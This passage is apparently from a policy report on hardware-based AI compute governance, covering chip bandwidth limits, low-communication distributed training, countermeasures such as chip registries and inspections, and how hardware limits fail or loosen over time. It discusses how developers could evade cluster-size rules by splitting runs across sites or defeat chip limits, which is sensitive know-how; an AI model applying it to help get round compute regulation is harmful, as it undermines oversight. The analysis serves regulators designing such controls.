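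During training, these measures used up to 20 of each chip's cores for communication instead of arithmetic, and the routing rule limited which experts the model could combine. Even with the in-server links slowed by more than half, DeepSeek still produced a model that Zhao and colleagues rank with the state of the art at the time.

The episode is weak evidence about strict limits, because Nvidia had slowed only the links inside the server. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek compensated with eight network cards per server, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. An H100 normally has a network link of the same speed, so DeepSeek could join thousands of chips into a cluster with connections as fast as those available to American developers. These connections were 50 times as fast as a limit of 1 GB/s per chip would allow. Under such a limit, DeepSeek could not simply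 have moved traffic from the links inside the server to the network.

The episode also doesn't prove that the slower links had no effect. Nobody trained the same model on full-speed H100s for comparison, so it is unknown how much time and money DeepSeek lost. The number of chips may have mattered more than their link speed. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. They don't specify the constraints.

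A threshold on a chip's total data rate does not distinguish links within a server from links between servers, though the latter matter most for building a very large cluster. It also let Nvidia choose the less damaging reduction. A limit meant to cap cluster size would have to apply specifically to traffic leaving the pod and be strict enough that developers could not design around it.

The US government dropped the link criterion in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published its report on V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. From then on, the A800 and the H800 needed licences because of their arithmetic speed alone. For the H20, Nvidia then reduced arithmetic speed instead of link speed.

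Manufacturers have been willing to redesign chips for export markets, and Burga would use this to obtain much stricter limits. Under the US rules of early 2025, a company in a partially restricted country could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without an individual licence. Burga proposed lowering this to 200 for ordinary chips and keeping the higher allowance for chips with certified security features, which could include fixed sets and restricted bandwidth. The offer would exclude China and Russia, because Burga expects a determined state to find ways round the features. Chips that restrict training would qualify under the draft rule from ten months after publication, which is ambitious for a mechanism that Ansari rates as speculative when built into the chip.

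### Nobody knows where to set the limit

In April 2026, Ansari found no published quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart answer part of this question by comparing training with text inference, but they do not cover scientific computing. They also warn that they extrapolated their inference figure from 16 chips to 128 and that their allowance for low-communication training is rough.

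Later work does not appear to have closed the gap. The thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from treaty proposals in July 2026 are all for computation. *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, from November, examines how much bandwidth AI workloads need to run well, and notes that reading prompts, like training, requires high sustained bandwidth for each chip. But a regulator needs to know how much each kind of work slows down as the links get slower. An experiment could measure this by running training, inference and several scientific programs on the same cluster at a range of link speeds.

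The answer would also depend on how developers train. Scher and Thiergart point out that training could become mostly inference, with models generating large amounts of text for a later model to learn from. Pods could do that work separately and send out only text, which fits within even the 1 Mbit/s limit. The limit would still restrict the stage that changes the weights and slow any method that regularly requires sending the pods new weights. But if most of the computation went into generating text with a fixed model, a developer could use 100,000 chips for one training project without connecting them into a large cluster.

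## Training spread over many sites

A limit on communication between chips works because in ordinary training the chips have to exchange updates after every step. In low-communication training, groups of chips train separately, exchange updates rarely and compress them heavily, so the groups can be in different cities and use ordinary internet connections. The chips within a group still need fast links, but the traffic between groups can fall a thousandfold or more.

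### Training apart and merging

Many current methods build on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the procedure:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains alone for a set number of steps, adjusting its weights after each one as usual.
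3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference sums up all the changes it has made since the last exchange.
4. The groups send one another these differences and average them.
5. A second optimiser (a rule for turning corrections into new weights) applies the average to the starting weights, and every group continues from the result.

If θ stands for the starting weights, θₘ for the weights of group m after training alone, and M for the number of groups, the average difference is:

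Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The simplest second optimiser would set the new weights to θ − Δ, the average of all the groups' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of each adjustment into the next. Its developers found that this produces a much better model than plain averaging.

In the earlier example, a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model needed about six hours to exchange one set of updates at 100 Mbit/s. Merging every 500 steps and sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the total traffic 2,000-fold. Each exchange then takes about 93 minutes, which averages 11 seconds per step. If the arithmetic for a step takes 20 seconds, the groups train for about 2.8 hours between exchanges. Their chips would be busy 64 per cent of the time if training stopped during the exchange, and nearly all the time if it continued.

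### Sending less and waiting less

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends a whole set of updates at once, so it needs high bandwidth for short periods. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn. The groups keep training while a fragment is being sent and merge it a few steps late, which hardly affects the model if the delay is short.

Developers compress updates in two main ways. Quantisation uses fewer bits for each number, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. A group can record what it left out and add it to a later update, so small changes still take effect eventually.

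*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose developers used all of these techniques. They divided most of the model's weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. That averages about 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than sending every change in 32 bits.

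These methods still make every group wait for the slowest one. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, uses a central program called the syncer to merge fragments from whichever groups are ready. The syncer can proceed with a single group, but it waits briefly for others when doing so does not delay training. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down misses some merges and catches up when it returns.

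Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. When split into eight independent groups, the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could drop its broken parts. Low-communication training also lets companies combine chips of different generations and use spare chips wherever they are.

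In DiLoCo, every group must have enough memory for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism over the internet avoids this, because each participant holds only a few layers. Participants exchange data throughout every step, but developers have learned to compress it about a hundredfold. Slow links are also less of a bottleneck for large models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it passes on but quadruples its arithmetic.

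### The cost in quality

When groups of chips train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the changes gives a worse model than training together. The penalty grows with the number of groups. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

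Google's newer results look better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with eight separate groups. The average scores on text benchmarks were 70.1 and 69.8. In the same experiments, using about 20 times as much compute raised the average by ten points, so a 1.5-fold loss of compute should have lowered it by a little over one point. The gap was only 0.3, about the size of the random variation between runs. They found similar results for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

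But if a regulator confined chips to small pods, a developer would have to use hundreds of groups rather than eight, and nobody has published a large run with that many whole copies of a model. By Epoch AI's rule, a few hundred groups would need about three times as much compute as one cluster. Researchers are working on this too. In *SPICE* (2026), each group exchanges a small part of its update with many others instead of a larger part with a few. This improved the model when bandwidth was scarce and reduced the loss of quality as the number of groups rose.

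### One owner or many

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of training that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines without central coordination. The technical methods overlap, but an authority can order a single company to stop, whereas a network of volunteers may have nobody in charge.

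Companies link their data centres mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, according to Kryś and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger run, which would use 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each connection would carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of what it would cost to build the data centres.

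With links that fast, the company would not need DiLoCo. It could exchange full updates after every step, which would take about a quarter of a second for every five seconds of arithmetic. Such a run would be easy to find, because every site would draw hundreds of megawatts. A communication limit in the chips would still work, because it would slow all data leaving a pod, whether the data travelled across a room or across a country.

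According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over slower links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centres can often provide this speed. In a simulation of eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 198.

Kryś and colleagues describe a movement of decentralised-training start-ups that want to build open models collectively and offer an alternative to the largest companies. They estimate that these firms had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. No project was fully decentralised by then, and most still relied on some central service. In 2026, the company Pluralis Research trained a model called Pluralis-8B on volunteers' machines. A single program admitted new participants to the training run, so an authority would have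 had at least one place to intervene.

### The runs so far

The table lists the best-documented runs. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token, the usual rule for this kind of model.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Chips | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | Ordinary internet |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight B200s | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up |
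| Google's four-region run (April 2026) | 12 billion | Not given | Not given | Google TPUs | 2–5 Gbit/s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | 1.3 Gbit/s down, 0.86 up |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | Hundreds of Mbit/s |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo with 8-bit updates. Each group of chips trained for about 38 minutes at a time, and merging the groups' updates then took 8.3 minutes, so the chips were training 82 per cent of the time. Only approved participants could join.

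Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B. A program scored each group's update by testing whether it improved the model, and a cryptocurrency network paid the contributors. Lidin and colleagues report that the model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. The results show that the method can produce a competent model, but not how much it reduces quality, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and used different data.

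Lidin and colleagues also report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5 per cent of the time. At 0.22 bits per weight, a group's update comes to about 2 gigabytes, and each group had to download the updates of up to 19 others. Downloading 38 gigabytes at the reported 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with 70 seconds of communication. Perhaps the speed limit applied to each chip rather than to the whole group. Even so, spreading the download over the whole round would require only about 240 Mbit/s, so an ordinary fast connection would be enough if training continued during the download.

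Orion-100B had more parameters but received very little training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that the company Macrocosmos divided the model between 16 single chips, ran three such copies in five US data centres and stopped after about two days because of the cost. By then, the model had processed a thousandth as many tokens as Covenant-72B. Cruz puts its training speed at 65 per cent of that of chips in one place, but this apparently excludes the pauses to merge weights, which would lower the figure to about 53 per cent. The run shows that single chips in different buildings can work together on a model of this size, but it was too short to show whether the finished model would be good. The company 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbit/s connections in July 2025, but the number of parameters does not show how much training the model received.

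The training of Pluralis-8B comes closest to the idea of a public network. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained the model over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards, with machines joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have, and the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven stages, so none had the complete weights.

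### Chips are scarcer than bandwidth

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years.

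Epoch AI doubts they will continue, mainly because decentralised projects will struggle to gather enough chips. Without the new methods, limited bandwidth would mean that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years. But Epoch AI thinks developers can combine merging, compression and overlapping to train much larger models than they have so far.

Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how many machines a project might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are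 unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

The results from 2026 support Epoch AI's view of the obstacles but not its growth trend. Developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet and ran a 100-billion-parameter model on scattered single chips, so bandwidth did not stop them from using larger models. Continued 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of the year, but the largest run in the table is about a twentieth of that, and no larger than the biggest runs Epoch AI had counted in 2025.

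Even Covenant-72B drew fewer groups than planned, so Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule. An average of 16.9 groups contributed to each round. Based on the published settings, the run took about 80 days at roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take more than 45 years.

These figures are a poor guide to what a government or a rich company could do, because Epoch AI's forecast concerns projects that have to attract volunteers or pay contributors. An organisation that already owns 100,000 chips could spread them over many sites. It has little reason to do so at present, because a single large cluster is more efficient, but a strict rule about large clusters would give it one.

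### Reinforcement learning needs even less communication

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores its answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. This second stage has become important for models that reason at length before they answer.

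Reinforcement learning spreads easily over many sites because most of the work is inference, and the machines that generate answers send back only text and scores. Kryś and colleagues say that a model may do 1,000 forward passes, one per generated token, for each update to its weights. The difference in compute is smaller. In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run at the time, generating answers took about four times as much compute as updating the weights.

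The generating machines do need new weights from time to time. INTELLECT-2 had 32 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, a full copy takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. The machines can keep working with an older version during the download, typically two to five updates behind. At 1 Mbit/s, the strict limit that Scher and Thiergart used as an illustration, the download would take about six days, which would severely slow a run that updated its weights often.

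INTELLECT-2 showed little improvement in ability. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

A limit aimed at pretraining therefore covers a shrinking part of how developers improve models. Developers can also skip pretraining by downloading a model such as Kimi K3 and applying reinforcement learning to it. The limit would still make new base models harder to create, but it would do much less to stop people from improving existing public ones.

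### Which limits still work

Training spread over many sites weakens communication limits the most. A limit of 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s) for a whole pod would not have slowed any of the runs in the table, because they all had less bandwidth than that between sites. With a limit of 1 Mbit/s, a group in the Covenant-72B run would have needed three and a half days to download the updates for a single round, instead of about a minute. A strict enough limit can still work against current methods, but it also restricts harmless uses, and a regulator would have to tighten it as compression improved.

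Caps on arithmetic speed still have their main effect when training is spread over many sites. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes where developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. Because separate groups of chips learn less efficiently, a developer would usually need more capped chips than in one cluster. But two side effects of slow chips become weaker, because the developer can divide a conspicuous power demand between many sites and a broken chip halts only its own group.

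A cap on a training run's total computation still depends on controlling the data that enters from other clusters. Delaying that data by a few seconds, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would hardly affect groups that merge every few hours, but a delay of months would stop them from merging usefully.

Operating licences depend much less on how the chips are arranged. Each chip needs a valid licence wherever it is, so dividing 10,000 chips between 100 buildings does not reduce the number of licences needed. Dividing them does make the authoriser's job harder if the chips appear to belong to 100 unrelated customers. Kryś and colleagues use the term compute structuring for splitting a run into smaller jobs, for example at different cloud companies, so that no job reaches a legal threshold. To detect this, the companies would have to share information about their customers and network traffic.

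Stopping a run also becomes harder. In ordinary training, a single broken chip can halt the entire cluster, so an authority could interrupt the run by refusing a few licences. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training when whole groups of chips drop out, so the authority would have to identify nearly all the chips and refuse to license them. A network without a central coordinator might also let replacements join at any time.

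Location checks, like licences, still work well when training is spread over many sites, because a chip can report its position as easily from a small site as from a large one. The checks could show that one owner's chips are in dozens of undeclared places.

### Finding the sites

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, built a simulator to test how well rules about large clusters would work. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds by spreading a run over sites too small for regulators to register, though this would cost more than using one cluster. The result depends on extrapolation, because the experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency estimates used at most 16 groups and 16 billion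 parameters. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the precise figures very uncertain for the largest runs.

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures by how well they would work if a government managed to introduce them, and recommends the first four.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
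| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The bandwidth caps in this table apply to internet connections, not to chips. Rahman rejects them because a government would have to slow ordinary customers' connections drastically to affect training. Monitoring is also unpromising, since most traffic is encrypted and low-communication training doesn't need unusual volumes of it.

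The memory threshold closes a gap in rules that define a cluster only by its computing speed, because memory determines how large a model a site can train by itself. Rahman would amend a proposed treaty, which already sets a computing-speed limit of 16 H100-equivalents, to require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. A developer who stayed below both limits would have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or split a larger model between sites and lose quality by compressing the traffic. Rahman estimates that the change would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ operations by about half, and that reaching the same model quality would take about five times as many sites. Most research groups would not have to register, since an ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes.

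More sites also mean more people who know about the project. Someone has to buy, install and repair the chips at each one, and any of these workers could report it. Rahman suggests rewarding people who report unauthorised training, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial crimes by paying informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that has passed the Senate, would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export rules. A reward programme for unauthorised training could start at once because it requires no change to the chips, but it would reach few people inside a foreign government's project.

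Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear facilities. One site might hold evidence of the others. But a training run that can survive losing a group would continue elsewhere, so Rahman recommends a coordinated inspection of all suspected sites. Investigators could also look for smaller chip purchases that add up to a large cluster, much as banks look for customers who split payments to avoid reporting rules.

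A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. It would be especially useful against spread-out training, which usually needs more chips than training in a single cluster. Location checks would let an authority find the sites directly, and it would also be a warning if many chips stopped responding. Rahman also sees value in operating licences and fixed sets, though today's chips have neither. Fixed sets could block the exchange of updates between groups if their outside links were slow enough. Low-communication training can combine different kinds of chip, so a developer could use older, untracked chips alongside registered ones while the older chips remained useful.

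## Do hardware limits last longer than software limits?

Hardware limits are usually harder to remove than software limits, but they are also harder to correct, and better algorithms weaken both. The argument that hardware limits last longer has four premises:

1. The owner cannot remove the limit by changing software.
2. Removing it physically costs money and risks damage for every chip, whereas anyone can copy a software bypass.
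3. The limit goes wherever the chip goes.
4. The resource it restricts continues to matter.

The argument applies mainly to chips that a developer owns. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company does not control the machines, so the company can enforce its rules with ordinary software for as long as it likes. Ansari notes, however, that customers can avoid such rules by moving to a provider in a less strict country, and that the rules do not cover privately owned chips.

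### Limits that depend on firmware

Many proposed hardware limits rely on firmware, which can contain the same kinds of error as other software. Rohlf expects a hostile state to extract the firmware from a chip and search it for mistakes. The state might also try to steal the source code or break into the computers of the engineers who write it. Secure processors often run code written in C, a language in which it is easy to make memory-handling errors, and one such error can be enough to defeat the whole system.

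Nvidia's hash-rate limiter failed in this way. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying gaming chips faster than Nvidia could make them. In February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved their speed, without slowing games. Nvidia described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware, meant to stop owners from removing the limiter.

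Within about a month, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that disabled the limiter on some of these chips. The company extended the limiter to other models that spring, and outside programmers gradually recovered more of the lost speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released a program that any owner could download to restore full speed on most of the affected chips. The limiter had lasted about 15 months. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using mining, the activity the limiter was meant to restrict.

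A cap in the circuits or fuses is much less likely to fail this way. It slows every program, so no code has to detect what the owner is doing, and a new driver cannot restore missing arithmetic units. An operating licence falls in between, because it depends on secret keys and on code that checks signatures.

Some secure hardware has survived years of attacks. CNAS cites the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's iPhones, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up. But Rohlf doubts the comparison is reassuring, because a government trying to escape export controls would invest far more than people who want to unlock a phone. Rohlf advises designers to assume that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw.

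### The cost of unlocking each chip

Suppose an attacker spends F on finding a way past a limit and c on applying it to each chip. For n chips, the total is:

cost = F + c × n

With a software bypass, c is close to zero because the attacker can copy the program. Rohlf argues that a limit with lasting value must make the cost of an attack rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A limit fails this test if the same flaw works on every chip, even if the chips have special security circuits. A limit does much better if an attacker must extract a different secret from each chip.

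Even a high cost per chip deters some owners more than others. Suppose a method to defeat a physical barrier costs $20 million to develop and $2,000 per chip to apply. An owner of 100 chips would pay $202,000 per chip, an owner of 10,000 would pay $4,000, and an owner of 100,000 would pay $2,200. An owner who ruins half the chips in the process also has to buy two for every one that survives. A physical barrier is therefore most effective against small owners, who are also the least able to train a frontier model.

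Researchers have broken secure processors many times, sometimes with physical access. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Intel's version is SGX, whose history Ansari calls cautionary because researchers kept finding serious weaknesses in it. Rohlf thinks a state that can buy many chips to experiment on can usually overcome physical protections.

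Petrie proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks on a chip, because any single security mechanism may fail. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting past any one block without damaging the chip. The chance of getting past all of 1,000 blocks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 blocks it is about one in 22,000. An attacker who succeeded once would have to start again on the next chip.

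That calculation assumes the blocks fail independently. A shared design error might defeat the whole chip, so Petrie suggests varying the physical layout of the blocks as well as their kind. Petrie also calls for an audit of the finished layout to confirm that every path through the chip passes several blocks.

A thief who steals a signing key avoids the cost of opening each chip. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can sign, and giving different batches of chips different keys. If a million chips came in 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them. Destroying every copy of a key would permanently stop its chips from working, so the authoriser needs backups in several places, each of which a thief could attack.

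### Smugglers, companies and states

A smuggler usually wants to resell chips and is unlikely to have a laboratory. Chips that need licences the buyer cannot get are worth much less, so even a moderately secure limit could make smuggling less profitable. The limit would fail if someone published a bypass that buyers could install themselves, as NiceHash did for miners.

A company may have excellent engineers, but it also has property that a court can seize, suppliers that can cut it off and employees who may report it. The limit only has to make cheating not worth the expense and risk. A company that can legally rent more computing power has little reason to spend millions of dollars unlocking its own chips.

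The main adversary Petrie considers is more capable than either. It is a secret project outside any government, with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. Petrie wants to stop it from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. For 10,000 chips, the project could spend up to $100,000 on buying and unlocking each one.

States are the hardest attackers to defend against. Petrie notes that a state may take part in designing or manufacturing the chips, may know secret weaknesses in cryptography, and may attack the limits openly instead of hiding the work. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection may have to withstand such attackers. Nobody has shown that an AI chip can do so, and even if a design had stopped every smuggler and company so far, that would not be evidence that it could stop a state.

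### Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

Ansari prefers tamper-evident hardware to tamper-proof hardware, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot physically stop a government from diverting material, but they make it likely that other governments will find out.

For AI chips, the manufacturer could seal each chip in an enclosure that erases its secret keys or blows its fuses when someone opens it. An inspector would then ask the chip to prove its identity and would examine the seal. If the owner has altered a share p of the chips and inspectors examine m of them at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is:

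P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The number of chips inspectors need to examine depends on the kind of limit. An owner who wants to run a tenth of its chips without licences has to alter that tenth, and a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. A limit on communication is harder to inspect, because an owner might defeat it by altering a single chip in each pod of 128. Inspectors would then need to examine about 380 chips to have the same chance of finding one.

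Both figures rest on the assumptions that every alteration leaves a trace and that the owner shows inspectors all its chips. A register of chips would help, since inspectors could ask to see any chip on it. Tamper evidence does little against smuggling, because inspectors would never see the chips that smugglers have taken out of the system.

Inspections also have to be frequent. A state that unlocked 100,000 H100s the day after an annual inspection could complete a dozen 29-day runs of 10²⁶ operations before the next one. Monthly visits or continuous camera monitoring would leave much less time, but a government willing to expel the inspectors could still finish a run while others debated how to respond.

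Establishing what an unaltered chip should contain is also difficult. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, the institute where Rahman works, identifies hardware auditability as the biggest problem with trusted execution environments. A chip with 80 billion transistors could contain a hidden circuit that lets its maker bypass the limit. Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the audited design. Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and others whose highest level combines such destructive testing with short-notice inspections. Brundage and the others consider that level not yet feasible.

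### When the limit itself is wrong

Because a hardware limit is hard to remove, it is also hard to correct after the chips are sold. When the United States decided in October 2023 that slower links were not enough, it could stop further sales of the A800 and H800, but it could not slow the ones already in China. When it loosened its policy in January 2026 and began to consider sales of H200s to China, the H20s that Chinese companies already owned stayed as slow as before.

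A flaw in a chip's circuits lasts as long as a limit built into them. A software company can release a fix within days, whereas a chip designer has to make a new chip and wait for it to replace the old ones. Firmware is easier to change, but Rohlf points out that an adversary holds the device, and an owner who benefits from a flaw will not install a fix voluntarily. The authoriser could withhold licences until the owner updates the chip, but this would not work if the flaw lets the chip run without them.

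Recent discoveries in cryptography show how quickly this could become a problem. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that tests of unreleased AI models, at both Anthropic and OpenAI, had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods, but they do not extend to the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. The two companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later. Google also supports the US government's call for a faster change, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

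Petrie's main security block checks licences with ECDSA, a common signature method that is not one of the post-quantum standards. The method and the public key are both built into the circuits. A website can switch methods with a software update, but a chip with ECDSA in its circuits would have to keep using it. If somebody learned to forge ECDSA signatures, they could forge licences for those blocks for as long as the chip worked. Ansari writes more generally that when a method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the only remedy is to replace the hardware.

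Petrie anticipates such a discovery and proposes quantum-resistant methods for some blocks, in addition to the blocks without cryptography. A forged ECDSA licence would then unlock only part of the chip. Designers would have to include this protection before the weakness is discovered, and the authoriser would have to maintain several kinds of licence.

An adjustable limit avoids some of these difficulties by bringing back the software and keys that a fixed limit does without.

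| | Fixed limit | Adjustable limit |
|---|---|---|
| If the limit is badly chosen | It stays wrong for the life of the chip | An authorised party can change it |
| What an attacker can target | The circuits | The circuits, the update code and the signing keys |
| If cryptography fails | A simple speed cap is unaffected | An attacker may be able to forge permissions |
| If the authority disappears | The limit remains | The chip may stop or keep its last setting |
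| How to check it | One measurement may be enough | Inspectors also need to know the current setting |

A designer could combine the two kinds of limit by fixing an upper limit in the circuits and letting an authority adjust the speed below it. Someone who stole the authority's key could then raise the chip's speed only to that upper limit. But someone would still have to choose the upper limit years in advance, and one high enough to allow for mistakes might not restrict much.

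O'Gara and colleagues favour flexible mechanisms because nobody can predict which rules governments will want, and new hardware takes years to reach the market. They propose developing the tools early and deciding later whether to use them. This is a good argument for adjustable limits if the update system is secure, but otherwise the flexibility mostly helps attackers.

### Better algorithms weaken every fixed cap

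Even a cap that nobody can break becomes looser as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model, and related the score to training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra computation raises the score, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb, the computation needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues put k at 0.168, based on three families of Meta's Llama models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for the same score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

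After three years, the gain is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would then permit a model as capable as one that needed about 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations when the cap began. To keep capability where it was, an authority would have to lower the cap to about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B's developers used slightly more than that to train it over the internet. About 135 H100s, or 17 ordinary servers, could perform 4.6 × 10²³ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so a regulator that began by watching a few giant clusters would have to watch groups of servers that small.

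Hardware also becomes cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. Together with a sixfold annual gain from better algorithms, this would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability nearly eightfold a year. They conclude that a monitoring scheme must either cover a large share of the world's AI chips from the start or keep expanding.

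The sixfold figure is uncertain. Estimates across the three Llama families range from no gain to 50-fold a year, and the method assumes that small and large training runs benefit equally. Scher and Thiergart use an older estimate of threefold. Ho and colleagues got about ninefold when they looked at the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the computation needed to match an existing model falls about 60-fold a year. A critic replied that the result depends mainly on including models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. It is unsurprising that later developers matched those models with much less. But the drop could still matter to a regulator who wants to keep a particular ability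 out of reach, regardless of how much computation the first model with that ability used.

| Yearly gain | Gain after three years | Time for a fixed cap to loosen tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 216 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 729 | 13 months |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 7 months |

A new chip takes time to design, so a cap built into it starts to loosen before the first sale. CNAS gives a range of 18 months to four years for developing such hardware. At a sixfold yearly gain, a cap chosen when development began would be about 15 times looser after 18 months and about 1,300 times looser after four years.

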